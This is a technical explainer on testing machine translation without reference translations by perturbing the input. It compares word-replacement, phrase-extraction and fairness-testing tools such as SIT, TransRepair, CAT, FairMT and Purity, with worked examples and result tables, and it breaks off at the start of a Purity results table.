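# Testing machine translation by changing the input: word replacement, paraphrase, template and repair methods compared

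## How a translation system can be tested without reference translations

Developers usually measure machine translation software, such as Google Translate or Bing Microsoft Translator, against reference translations, which human translators write for a fixed set of test sentences. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead changes a sentence in a controlled way, has the system translate both versions, and checks whether the two translations relate to each other as they should. This requires no reference translations, so testers can use text that nobody has translated before, which is most of what users type.

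### What a score leaves out

The best-known score, BLEU, measures how many short runs of words in the system's output also occur in the reference. A translation can score well on BLEU and still mislead its reader. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) gives an example from the Zurich Zoo's website. A German sentence offered free entry to children up to 15 on their birthday, if they showed ID. Google Translate left out the birthday, and the zoo's staff refused free entry to a 14-year-old whose father had trusted the English. All 20 words of the faulty translation occur in the correct version, as do all 19 of its two-word runs, 17 of its 18 three-word runs and 15 of its 17 four-word runs. After BLEU's penalty for being three words too short, the faulty translation still scores about 82 out of 100.

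BLEU then pools these counts over the whole test set. In a set of a thousand sentences of similar length, each sentence supplies about a thousandth of the total, however serious its mistakes are. Facebook's software once translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A system can get a good BLEU score and still make a few errors like this. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate figure makes it hard to see where a model fails and how to fix it.

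Human references are costly to write, and they are not always among the best translations. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. One system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one pair, but human judges placed it considerably lower. For the next round, WMT (2026) told participants in its score-prediction task to expect references for some language pairs but probably not all, and these would be machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected.

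### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a payroll program, it can be a table of right answers. But a sentence has many good translations, and for a new sentence the tester may not have even one. This is the oracle problem, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes as the situation in which the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

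T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to test programs when the correct output is unknown. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 48,731, but knows that −48,731 must have the same square. If the program returns different results for the two numbers, the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer.

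The rule behind such a test is a metamorphic relation. Write *f* for the system, *x* for the original input and *x′* for the changed one. The relation then has the form

*R*(*x*, *x′*) ⇒ *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)).

Whenever the two inputs are related by *R*, the two outputs must be related by *S*. For squaring, *R* is "*x′* equals −*x*" and *S* is "the outputs are equal". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the same definition for two or more inputs. Zheng and colleagues use a broader definition that lets the tester build the changed input from an earlier output. Round-trip translation, in which the system translates a sentence into another language and back, needs this broader definition.

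He and colleagues give an example from Google Translate in 2019, translating English into Chinese. The original sentence is "I live on campus with smart people." One changed sentence replaces "smart" with "cute", and another replaces it with "tall". *R* holds if the two English sentences differ in one word and the new word is the same part of speech as the old one. *S* holds if the two Chinese sentences have the same grammatical structure.

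For "smart" and "cute", the system produced Chinese sentences that were identical except for the adjective, roughly "I with smart [or cute] people live on campus." For "tall", it produced a sentence meaning "I live on campus, I am tall," which leaves out the people and describes the speaker as tall instead. A program can flag this error without a reference translation by drawing a parse tree (a diagram of the grammar) for each Chinese sentence and detecting that the third tree has a different shape.

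The conflict alone does not show which of the two translations is wrong, so He and colleagues give the tester both the original and the changed sentence, each with its translation.

A person has to think of the relation only once, and a program can then apply it to as many sentences as it can collect. Terragni speaks of millions of test cases without a single label. But the relation is less certain than the one for squares. Arithmetic guarantees that a number and its negative have the same square, whereas it is only reasonable to expect that "smart" and "tall" call for the same Chinese sentence structure. Cho and colleagues say that in language tasks a metamorphic relation is more of a guideline.

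### Black-box tests and their three types

All this is black-box testing, which uses only the system's inputs and outputs, not the model's code, weights or training data. Outsiders can therefore test commercial translation services and rerun the same tests after the provider replaces the model.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of the world's machine translation. Most participants in the 2025 WMT comparison used them, according to Kocmi and colleagues, and the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won in 14 language pairs. Google has also put Gemini into Google Translate, starting with users in the United States and India and with translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Chinese. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) dates the rollout to December 2025. The 2019 results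 on Google Translate, including the campus sentence, are therefore out of date. They show what kind of mistake a test can find but are weak evidence of how often today's service makes it.

When the system under test is a language model, its input consists of the sentence and an instruction, such as "Translate this into Chinese". Only the sentence may change between the two runs. If the instruction changes too, the tester can't tell which change caused a conflict between the translations. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested instructions with many kinds of user error on six models and three language pairs. They found that the choice of instruction affected translation quality more than most realistic errors in its wording did.

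A test may also fail by chance, because a model can answer the same input differently on another day. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 tests that had broken a relation, on tasks other than translation, and reran each one nine times. Over the ten runs, 28% failed every time and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems right for an overall failure rate. But more than a third of the tests failed in no more than half of the runs, so anyone acting on a single pair should rerun it first.

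Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method sorts black-box tests of language software into three types. They tried it on sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), spotting duplicate questions and reading comprehension. The types also apply to translation, with some adjustment.

A minimum functionality test checks one ability using a set of simple inputs with known answers. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues filled a template, a sentence pattern with slots, to get sentences like "I didn't love the food", which the software should rate as negative. For translation, the tester can use a template where part of the correct output is known in advance. In "I live on campus with ___ people", for instance, a bilingual dictionary can supply acceptable translations for each adjective in the slot. The tester then needs known answers only for a word or phrase, not the whole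 sentence.

In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline should not alter its sentiment. Such a strict test seldom works for translation, because the new word has to be reflected in the output. The tester instead expects the translation to stay the same except where the input changed, as when "smart" is swapped with "cute". Most perturbations that researchers have tried on translation are tests of this kind. They replace a word with a similar one, translate a phrase on its own outside its sentence, insert an optional phrase, or reword the whole sentence.

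A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet at an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. In translation, the test usually changes the meaning of a sentence and checks that the translation's meaning changes too. If "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus without smart people" get the same Chinese translation, the system has failed to convey the difference between "with" and "without".

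Cho and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 24 metamorphic relations for translation in 14 studies. Most of these relations require the translations, or some part of them, to stay equivalent.

### What counts as a translation error

A translation error is a part of a translation that misstates, omits or adds to the source. He and colleagues sorted the errors they found in Google Translate and Bing in 2019 into five types, under slightly different names from those used here:

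- Omission: "lying to Congress", which is a crime, became simply "lying".
- Addition: "another service", in a sentence about memorial services, became "another church service".
- Wrong word: "the South", meaning a region of the United States, became "South Korea".
- Wrong modification: "prisoners of privilege" became "prisoners' privilege", so that each noun took over the other's role.
- Wrong logic: "serving the country in elected office" became "serving in the elected office as a country". Each word has a counterpart in the output, and the relations between them are wrong.

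One sentence can contain several of these errors. The campus translation drops the people and attaches "tall" to the wrong person, so it has both an omission and a wrong modification. Wrong words were the most common error in both systems. Among the sentences ranked most suspicious, 44 from Google and 54 from Bing had a wrong word, while four from Google and two from Bing had a wrong modification.

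The "privilege" sentence also shows why changing the input helps. Google Translate correctly translated the original, which said "bastions of privilege". The error appeared only after "bastions" was replaced with "prisoners", so a test on the original sentence alone would have missed it.

### Why a violation is not an error

A violation is a pair of translations that breaks the metamorphic relation. It is evidence of an error, but correct translations can sometimes break the relation, and a pair that satisfies it can still contain an error.

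| | Both translations are correct | At least one translation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The relation holds | Rightly passed: "smart" and "cute" | Missed error: both translations leave out "on campus" |
| The relation is broken (a violation) | False alarm: both are right but worded or ordered differently | Error found: "smart" and "tall" |

False alarms can arise because two correct translations may differ. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (Xie, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The app will be released next Sunday when everything is ready", with "Sunday" replaced by "year" in the changed version. Google Translate put the "when" clause in the middle of one Chinese sentence and at the start of the other, both of which were acceptable. An existing testing tool scored their similarity at 37.8%, below its threshold, and reported a violation. In another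 pair, the system used two different Chinese words for "tests", both acceptable, but a tool that compared the words as text treated them as a conflict. False alarms can also occur when a change meant to preserve the input's meaning alters it.

The top right cell is the more worrying one. If a system translates "campus" as "camp" in every test sentence, its translations agree, and no consistency rule will expose the mistake. A different perturbation might, if it leads the system to translate the word correctly once. Other errors in this cell are inconsistent but pass because the comparison is too coarse. Xie and colleagues show a pair in which the same English phrase became "removed from shelves" in one translation and "delete list" in the other, but the two parse trees were similar enough to pass.

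Cho and colleagues measured how often each of these cases occurs in about 560,000 tests on three language models, including GPT-4, using data with known answers. The tasks did not include translation, so the figures are only a rough guide. In 53% of the tests the relation held and the original answer was correct, and in 10% the relation broke and the original answer was wrong. In 27% the relation held although the original answer was wrong, so the relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers. In the remaining 11% the relation broke although the original answer was correct, but many of these cases will be real errors in the answer to the changed input, for which the data had no label.

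Three of the researchers read more than 900 violations and judged 62% of them to be genuine faults. They found similar results in eight earlier studies on translation, where the highest false-alarm rate in each study was between 22% and 57%.

Precision, recall and F1 summarise such results. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the test reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. Suppose a set of translated pairs contains 200 real cases, and a test reports 100 pairs, of which 70 are real. Precision is 70%, recall is 35%, and F1 is about 47%. To measure precision, somebody has to read the reported pairs. Measuring recall takes much more work because somebody must also read the pairs that the test passed.

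Recall also depends on what a study counts as a real case. Xie and colleagues count true violations, so a test could reach 100% recall and still miss every mistake that the system makes identically in both translations.

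## Replacing one word and comparing the translations

Swapping one word is the easiest change to automate. An early tool took sentences like "Tom likes Nike", replaced the person or brand with another, and checked whether the two translations differed by more than one word. He et al. objected that this works only for simple subject-verb-object sentences, which rules out most real text. Their structure-invariant testing (SIT), the method behind the campus example, replaces a word in ordinary sentences and compares the grammar of the translations instead of their words.

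### Structure-invariant testing step by step

SIT first hides one noun or adjective in the original sentence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then uses the words on both sides of the gap to predict which words could fill it. BERT learned this task from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Pinjia He and colleagues had considered choosing replacements by general word similarity, but that method ignores the rest of the sentence. It might, for example, replace "fork" with "plate" in "a fork in the road."

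SIT keeps the predicted words that are the same part of speech as the hidden word, uses each to make one new sentence, and moves on to the next noun or adjective. It doesn't replace verbs or other words, to avoid strange or ungrammatical sentences. The new word has to fit the gap but may mean something quite different, such as "tall" in place of "smart".

The system under test then translates all the sentences, and a parser draws a tree for each translation. SIT can use constituency trees, which group words into phrases, or dependency trees, in which a labelled link such as "subject" ties each word to another. With either kind, it ignores the shape of the tree and only counts the labels. For dependency trees, let *n*<sub>r</sub>(*t*) be the number of links with label *r* in translation *t*. The distance between two translations is

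*d*(*t*, *t′*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> |*n*<sub>r</sub>(*t*) − *n*<sub>r</sub>(*t′*)|.

Take the campus sentences again. Word for word, the Chinese for "smart" runs "I with smart *de* people live at campus inside", where *de* is a particle that links the adjective to its noun. The Chinese for "tall" runs "I live at campus inside, build tall". Parsing both by hand gives these counts:

| Type of link | "Smart" translation | "Tall" translation | Difference |
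|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 1 (live) | 1 (live) | 0 |
| Subject | 1 (I) | 2 (I, build) | 1 |
| Noun attached to the verb by a preposition | 2 (people, campus) | 1 (campus) | 1 |
| Preposition or similar marker | 3 (with, at, inside) | 2 (at, inside) | 1 |
| Adjective before a noun | 1 (smart) | 0 | 1 |
| Linking particle | 1 (*de*) | 0 | 1 |
| Added clause | 0 | 1 (tall) | 1 |
| Punctuation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
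| **Distance** | | | **7** |

A parser might label one or two links differently, which would change the total slightly. The "cute" translation has the same counts as the "smart" one, so its distance is 0.

SIT reports a changed sentence when its distance exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues used a threshold of 4 in their main experiment, which catches the "tall" sentence, but their stricter setting of 15 would miss it. When several changed sentences exceed the threshold, SIT lists the *k* farthest ones with the original and counts the whole list as one issue, so an original sentence can produce at most one issue.

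Because SIT counts labels, it tolerates differences in word order. "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" differ greatly as strings of characters, but their grammatical relations are the same. However, some serious errors also leave the counts unchanged. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have a distance of 0. The distance is also 0 when the only difference between two sentences is that a wrong noun has replaced the right one.

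### What SIT found in 2019

To test SIT, He and colleagues took 200 English sentences from CNN articles, half about politics and half about business. SIT made about nine changed versions of each sentence, or about 1,800 in total. Google Translate and Bing each translated all the original and changed sentences into Chinese. The run with Google took about 25 minutes, and SIT spent about 24 of them waiting for translations.

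With dependency trees and a threshold of 4, SIT reported 92 issues for Google and 100 for Bing. The researchers read every issue and found that 64 of Google's and 70 of Bing's had an error in the translation of either the original sentence or the farthest changed sentence. The share of issues with such an error, called top-1 accuracy, was 69.5% for Google and 70% for Bing. Top-3 accuracy also includes issues with an error in the translation of the second or third farthest sentence.

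The baseline method compared the translations as raw text, counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

| What SIT compares | Google, top-1 | Google, top-3 | Bing, top-1 | Bing, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 55.0% | 66.0% | 58.8% | 71.5% |
| Constituency trees | 61.3% | 68.3% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Dependency trees | 69.5% | 73.9% | 70.0% | 78.0% |

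Raw text does worst in every column, but the gap roughly halves when the tester reads three changed sentences instead of one. So much of the benefit of parsing is that it makes a faulty sentence more likely to come first on the list. A tester without a good parser for the target language can close some of the gap by reading further down the list. This takes little extra time because the sentences in an issue differ by only one word.

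Top-1 accuracy counts a reported issue as correct if the sentences shown contain any translation error, even one that did not cause the difference in structure. This probably helps to explain why wrong words were the most common error that SIT found, although many of them would not alter the counts. The reported issues contained 55 distinct errors in Google's translations of the original sentences and 60 in Bing's, which anyone reading those translations could have found without perturbing the input. The changed sentences, up to three per issue, added 79 errors for Google and 66 for Bing that did not occur in the originals. SIT's recall is unknown because He and colleagues did not read the sentences that it passed.

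They traced the false alarms to three causes. BERT sometimes proposed a word that made no sense in context, such as "on the fact" for "on the way", which changed the structure of the translation. The parser sometimes made mistakes. And some phrases have two correct translations with different structures, like "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

Raising the threshold to 15 increased top-1 accuracy to 86% on Bing but produced fewer reports. He and colleagues suggest a low threshold for intensive testing before a release and a high one for tests that run continuously on text from the web, since the supply of sentences there is endless and a missed error matters less.

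### TransRepair compares the wording

*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes TransRepair, a tool that instead takes its replacements from a fixed list of word pairs and compares the wording of the translations. It also tries to repair inconsistent translations, using the translations of the changed sentences.

The list rests on word vectors, which are rows of numbers that a program derives from the company a word keeps in a large body of text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

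sim(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (**v**₁ · **v**₂) ÷ (|**v**₁| |**v**₂|).

A pair of words goes on the list only if its similarity is above 0.9 in both GloVe and SpaCy, two vector models trained on different texts. This gave 131,933 pairs. The pairs are meant to be words that occur in similar contexts, such as "boys" and "girls", and need not be synonyms like "buy" and "purchase".

TransRepair replaces only nouns, adjectives and numbers, one at a time. A grammar filter then parses the changed sentence and discards it if the new word is a different part of speech from the original. For example, "one" and "another" have similar word vectors, but replacing "one" in "a good one" gives the ungrammatical "a good another".

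The list produced 21,960 candidates from 2,001 sentences of news commentary, and the filter removed 17,268 of them. The remaining 4,692 came from 1,323 originals, so a third of the sentences went untested. Two of the researchers checked 400 of these remaining candidates and accepted 397 as usable. The three rejects changed "a kind spirit" to "a sort spirit", "a great shame" to "a good shame", and two earthquakes "with magnitude 4.4 and 4.5 respectively" to six earthquakes with the same two magnitudes.

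#### The consistency score

TransRepair should compare the two translations with the replaced word left out, but it does not know which words in the output translate that word. It gets round this by trying several deletions and keeping the best match. Sun and colleagues illustrate the first step with two translations written as letters, where each letter stands for a word:

- A B C D F
- B B C G H F

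A standard text-comparison program finds the slices where the two translations differ, which are "A" and "D" in the first and "B" and "G H" in the second. TransRepair deletes one slice at a time and also keeps the full translation, which gives three versions of each. It then compares every version of the first translation with every version of the second.

One of its similarity measures takes the longest sequence of words that both versions contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the longer version. Here the longest shared sequence is always "B C F", so the nine scores are 3 divided by 4, 5 or 6:

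| | B B C G H F | B C G H F | B B C F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A B C D F** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **B C D F** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **A B C F** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The consistency score is the highest of the nine, 0.75. If the second translation had been "A B C G F", the only slices would have been "D" and "G". Deleting both would leave "A B C F" on each side and give a perfect score of 1. In effect, TransRepair ignores one local difference, on the assumption that it comes from the replaced word, and lowers the score for any others.

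It ignores slices longer than five words because they are unlikely to be the translation of a single word. Choosing the highest score also favors the system being tested, which reduces false alarms.

#### Results on Google Translate and a research model

Sun and colleagues set the threshold by labelling 100 of Google's translations by hand and choosing the value that best matched their labels. For the measure above, this was 0.963, which is strict enough that one leftover character counts as a violation in a translation of up to 27 Chinese characters. In a longer translation, the tool can miss a single leftover character, which may matter. It missed a pair in which one translation had an extra character meaning "but". It also raised false alarms when the system used two unrelated-looking Chinese phrases that both mean "not yet".

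The researchers tested English-to-Chinese translation by Google Translate and by a model they trained on about 23 million sentence pairs. Their model was a Transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies today's language models. Two of the researchers read 298 pairs of translations from each system and called a pair inconsistent if, apart from the replaced word, the translations differed in meaning or tone, or used different characters for a proper noun. By this standard, 36% of Google's pairs and 47% of the Transformer's were inconsistent.

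Averaged over its four similarity measures, TransRepair's F1 against these human judgements was 0.82 for Google and 0.88 for the Transformer. On the full set of 4,592 pairs, the BLEU-based measure flagged violations in 36% of pairs for Google and 40% for the Transformer. Sun and colleagues give these rates in their summary, and they are the lowest of the four measures. The highest were 41% and 46%.

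A shift in tone counts as an inconsistency even if each translation would be acceptable alone, so these results don't mean that Google mistranslated a third of the sentences. TransRepair's 0.82 also can't be compared with SIT's 70%, because TransRepair counted inconsistencies, while He and colleagues counted translation errors.

### CAT chooses the new word in context

The "sort spirit" mistake shows a weakness of the fixed list. GloVe gives each word one vector for all its uses, so "kind" meaning "gentle" and "kind" meaning "type" share one entry. *Improving Machine Translation Systems via Isotopic Replacement* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAT, a tool that chooses replacement words based on the sentence instead of taking them from a fixed list.

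Much like SIT, CAT masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. It then adds a check to remove words that fit the sentence but change its meaning too much. For example, "tall" fits the campus sentence as well as "smart" does, but says something quite different about the people. For this check, BERT processes the original and changed sentences in full and produces a vector for each word that reflects its context. CAT compares the old word's vector in the original sentence with the new word's vector in the changed sentence, and keeps the change only if the two are close.

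CAT's developers report that it detected 129% more translation bugs than TransRepair on Google Translate and a Transformer, and that it took 0.01 seconds to generate an input, compared with 0.41 seconds for TransRepair. Xie and colleagues later evaluated CAT and SIT alongside other tools.

Choosing the new word has received more attention than choosing which old word to replace, even though every extra changed sentence requires another translation. *Towards Effectively Testing Machine Translation Systems from White Box Perspectives* (2025) addresses the second choice using information from inside the translation model, which a black-box tester does not have.

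### How often small edits disturb a translation

SIT, TransRepair and CAT are tools for finding faults. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, wanted to know how common the underlying behaviour is. They call a model volatile if it behaves inconsistently across similar input sentences. To measure this, they made four kinds of edit, not all of them replacements:

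- delete one of 50 common adverbs, such as "now"
- raise a number by between 1 and 5
- insert a common word, such as "also"
- change the gender of a person, as from "He" to "She".

For insertions, they counted phrases in the WMT data. A word *w*₃ could go into the middle of the phrase *w*₁*w*₂*w*₄*w*₅ if the probability

*P*(*w*₃ | *w*₁*w*₂*w*₄*w*₅) = *C*(*w*₁*w*₂*w*₃*w*₄*w*₅) ÷ *C*(*w*₁*w*₂ • *w*₄*w*₅)

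was above a threshold. *C* is the number of times a phrase occurs, and the dot stands for any word. The formula gives the share of cases in which *w*₃ is the word that fills this particular gap.

They left out negation because adding "not" can correctly change the structure of the whole translation. They also edited the reference translation to match, so "43" became "45" in both languages. A tester who already has a reference for the original sentence can get one for the changed sentence this way with little effort.

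In this way they produced 10,000 changed sentences from the WMT test sets of 2013 to 2018. They translated between German and English with two models they had trained themselves, a Transformer and an older type, a recurrent neural network (RNN).

Changing one word can cause errors elsewhere in the translation. The Transformer translated the German sentence "Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden" ("I am relieved and very humble") as "I am relieved and very modest". Without "sehr" ("very"), the output became "I am easier and modest", even though "sehr" doesn't modify "erleichtert" ("relieved"). In another sentence, about an accident involving a coach with 43 senior citizens on board, changing 43 to 45 turned the passengers into "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger".

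Fadaee and Monz measured the disturbance in two ways. For the first, which was automatic, they counted the edits separating the two translations and measured the span from the first difference to the last, both in subword units (the words and pieces of words that the models process). Ideally, a one-word change would need no more than two edits. They called a change major if both figures were above 10, and found major changes in 18% of the RNN's translations and 13% of the Transformer's.

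For the second measure, annotators compared the translations in 400 randomly chosen cases, using the source sentences and references. They found that the edit changed translation quality in 26% of cases for the RNN and 19% for the Transformer. These are the paper's headline rates, and they include improvements. Deleting "sehr" made a good translation worse, but the same pair would have counted as an improvement if the tester had started with the shorter sentence and added the word.

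A major change can also be harmless. In one pair, a house number in a book title changed from 97 to 101. The model also switched from "the US" to "the United States" and rephrased a verb, but the annotators saw no difference in quality. The Transformer made fewer major changes than the RNN, yet more of them affected quality. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to rank systems, though it quickly finds pairs worth reading.

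The rates come from two models of around 2017 and are not a reliable guide to current systems. A tester who repeats the experiment on a large language model should also translate each original twice to measure how much the output varies at random, because only the difference beyond that is due to the edit.

### Swapping names and genders

The same test can show whether a system treats groups of people differently. In July 2019, in their work on TransRepair, Sun and colleagues found that when Google Translate translated a sentence about research into Chinese, it rendered "good" as "very good" if the subject was "men" or "male students", but as a phrase meaning "a lot" if the subject was "women" or "female students".

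*Fairness Testing of Machine Translation Systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FairMT, a tool that looks for such cases. It replaces a name in a sentence and the pronouns that refer to it. "Leroy will raise $1 billion or more for his re-election campaign" becomes a sentence about Carolyn and her campaign. For gender, the tool draws on 30 female and 30 male American names, which make 900 possible pairs. For country of origin, it pairs names of the same gender from different countries. It tries up to ten pairs per sentence and compares the two changed sentences with each other, not with the original.

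FairMT's oracle compares the meanings of the two translations. A language model called SBERT turns each translation into a vector, and FairMT reports a potential issue if the cosine similarity of the two vectors falls below a threshold.

A low score could mean only that the system translates this sentence badly. FairMT therefore also uses CAT's method to replace words unrelated to gender or origin, and drops the case if one of these changes also pushes the score below the threshold. For instance, Google Translate lost the negation in a sentence beginning "Nor is Mildred promise [sic] to enact immediate cuts" when "Zachary" replaced "Mildred", but also when "extra" replaced "additional", so the name was not the problem.

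One case that remained after the second test concerned a president's decision to go to war. Google's Chinese translation correctly meant that feminism was unlikely to have played any role when the sentence named "President Emily", but meant that feminism had played a role when it named "President Lance".

The tool made 36,514 gender pairs from 5,406 English sentences. The researchers checked 100 of them and rejected one, in which "She has been called the Queen of Elections" had become a sentence about "He". They collected Google's Chinese translations between June and September 2023, and also tested a Transformer and T5, an earlier language model from Google. At a threshold of 0.80, the gender results were as follows:

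| System | Potential issues | Left after the second test | Genuine, in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 283 | 211 | 36 |
| T5 | 1,019 | 622 | 46 |
| Transformer | 1,296 | 913 | 45 |

Google's 211 issues come to about 0.6% of its pairs, far below the 36% that TransRepair reported in 2019. The difference is not evidence that the service improved, because FairMT ignores most differences in wording and then removes the cases it attributes to poor translation. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. Google had 39 issues at 0.70 and 659 at 0.85, while the share of genuine cases in the samples changed little, from 72% to 76%.

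"Genuine" here means that the two translations differ in meaning. The researchers separately judged whether a translation unfairly favoured one gender. At 0.80, they judged that 32 of Google's 50 sampled cases did, against 16 for T5 and 10 for the Transformer, even though Google had the fewest issues.

The second test never replaces one female name with another, so it can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular names Emily and Lance. If "President Claire" also produced the wrong meaning, the fault would lie in how the system handles particular names. Before attributing conflicts to gender, a tester should swap names within each gender and check whether conflicts are rarer there than between genders.

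### When a correct translation has to change

All these tests assume that the new word affects only its own part of the translation. Grammar often spreads the effect further.

Replacing one English noun can change several words in the French translation because of gender. "The new car is expensive" is "La nouvelle voiture est chère", and "The new truck is expensive" is "Le nouveau camion est cher". Both translations are correct, but the only word they share is "est". TransRepair's method would find two differing slices in each sentence, one on either side of "est". Its best match would be "est chère" against "est cher", with a score of 0.5, and it would report a violation. Both translations have an article, an adjective, a subject, a linking verb and a final adjective, so SIT would give a distance of 0.

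Chinese has no such agreement, but it puts a classifier that depends on the noun between a number and the noun. "I bought three old horses" takes the classifier *pi*, and "I bought three old cows" takes *tou*. The adjective "old" is between the classifier and the noun, so the change again produces two separate slices. Each Chinese sentence has seven characters, and after the best deletion, five of the remaining six match. The score of 0.83 is well below the threshold of 0.963. SIT's distance is 0 here as well.

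Replacing one number with another can also change the ending of the noun in the translation. In Russian, for example, "two tables" is "dva stola", but "five tables" is "pyat' stolov".

A change in word order does not always cause a problem. French puts "grande" before the noun in "une grande maison" ("a big house") and "rouge" after it in "une maison rouge" ("a red house"). TransRepair deletes the adjective from each translation, which leaves "une maison" in both, and SIT ignores word order. TransRepair has trouble when a longer phrase moves, because it can delete only one short slice from each translation.

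SIT also has difficulty when the new word calls for a different construction. Spanish expresses "I am hungry" as "Tengo hambre", literally "I have hunger", but "I am tired" is "Estoy cansado", with a linking verb and an adjective. One translation has an object and the other a linking verb, so the distance is 2, which is half the threshold of 4 even though both translations are correct.

He and colleagues tested SIT only from English into Chinese, and the TransRepair and FairMT experiments used the same language pair. Chinese has no articles, no grammatical gender and no adjective endings, so comparing wording probably raises fewer false alarms in Chinese than in French or Russian. Anyone applying TransRepair to another language should reset its threshold of 0.963 using a newly labelled sample of translations.

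A tester can also reduce words to their dictionary forms before comparing them. "Nouvelle" and "nouveau" then become the same word, and so do "chère" and "cher". In the French example only the noun still differs, and the score rises to 1. However, the test can no longer detect real agreement errors, such as "la nouveau voiture".

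## Extracting, adding or removing part of a sentence

Word-replacement tests change one word in a sentence. Other tests leave a piece of text unchanged and vary how much text surrounds it. For example, the phrase "A movie based on Bad Blood" means the same on its own as in a longer sentence, so a system should translate it in much the same way both times.

Each test compares the translations of a shorter text and a longer one that contains it, so the longer translation should include whatever is in the shorter one. These tests don't replace words, so they don't need TransRepair's step of finding the replaced word and deleting it from both translations before comparing them. Researchers have built such pairs by taking a phrase out of its sentence, by adding an optional part to a shortened sentence, and by removing optional parts one after another.

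### Purity translates a phrase with and without its sentence

The three researchers behind SIT developed the first of these tests. He, Meister and Su (2020), in *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, call a phrase that should have similar translations in different contexts a referentially transparent input. The name comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if its value can replace it without changing what the program does. Write *r* for the phrase, *C*₁ and *C*₂ for two contexts, one of which may be empty, and *T* for the translation system. The metamorphic relation is

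dist<sub>r</sub>(*T*(*C*₁(*r*)), *T*(*C*₂(*r*))) ≤ *d*,

where dist<sub>r</sub> is the distance between the two translations of *r*, and *d* is a threshold that the tester chooses.

The tool Purity parses each sentence into a constituency tree and extracts all the noun phrases. It discards phrases with more than ten words, or with fewer than three words not counting function words such as "the" and "is". This favours phrases that are likely to have only one meaning. Purity then pairs each phrase with the full sentence and with any longer noun phrase that contains it. For example, if a sentence includes "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood", Purity pairs the sentence with this phrase, the sentence with "a movie based on Bad Blood", and the two phrases with each other. Because all the wording comes from published text, Purity avoids the strange sentences that BERT sometimes produced for SIT.

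The hard part is to find the phrase inside the longer translation. Word alignment could do this, but He and colleagues judged the existing tools to be inaccurate and often slow. Purity instead treats each translation as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order. If *B*<sub>short</sub> and *B*<sub>long</sub> are the two bags, the distance is

dist = |*B*<sub>short</sub> \ *B*<sub>long</sub>|,

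the number of word occurrences in the shorter translation that are missing from the longer one. For "two interesting books" and "we watched two movies and two basketball games", the distance is 2, because "interesting" and "books" are missing.

In Chinese, Purity counts each character as a word. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly on its own, but turned "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" into something like "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie". The count for this pair is as follows:

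| Character in the shorter translation | Meaning | In the longer translation? |
|---|---|---|
| *yi* | one | No |
| *bu* | classifier for films | No |
| *ji* | "based on", first character | Yes |
| *yu* | "based on", second character | No |
| *huai* | bad | Yes |
| *xue* | blood | Yes |
| *de* | linking particle | Yes |
| *dian* | "film", first character | Yes |
| *ying* | "film", second character | Yes |
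| **Distance** | | **3** |

The mistranslation isn't in any of the three missing characters. "Bad" and "blood" are in both translations, and a bag of words can't show that a book title has become a medical condition. Purity detects the error only because Bing's mistranslation also changed some of the small words around the title.

The distance rises if the longer translation leaves out part of the phrase, but it can stay at 0 if the longer translation adds something or the shorter one leaves something out. He and colleagues point out that the longer text is often the shorter text of another pair, where the tool can detect the addition. But this doesn't help with a full sentence, which is always the longer text.

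### What Purity found in 2020

He and colleagues reused the 200 CNN sentences from their SIT experiment. Purity found 335 suitable phrases in 139 of the sentences, so the other 61 went untested. The phrases formed 620 pairs, which Google Translate and Bing translated into Chinese. Two of the researchers checked both translations in every reported pair for errors.

| Threshold *d* | Google: pairs reported | Google: pairs with an error | Bing: pairs reported | Bing: pairs with an error |
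|---|---|---|---|---|
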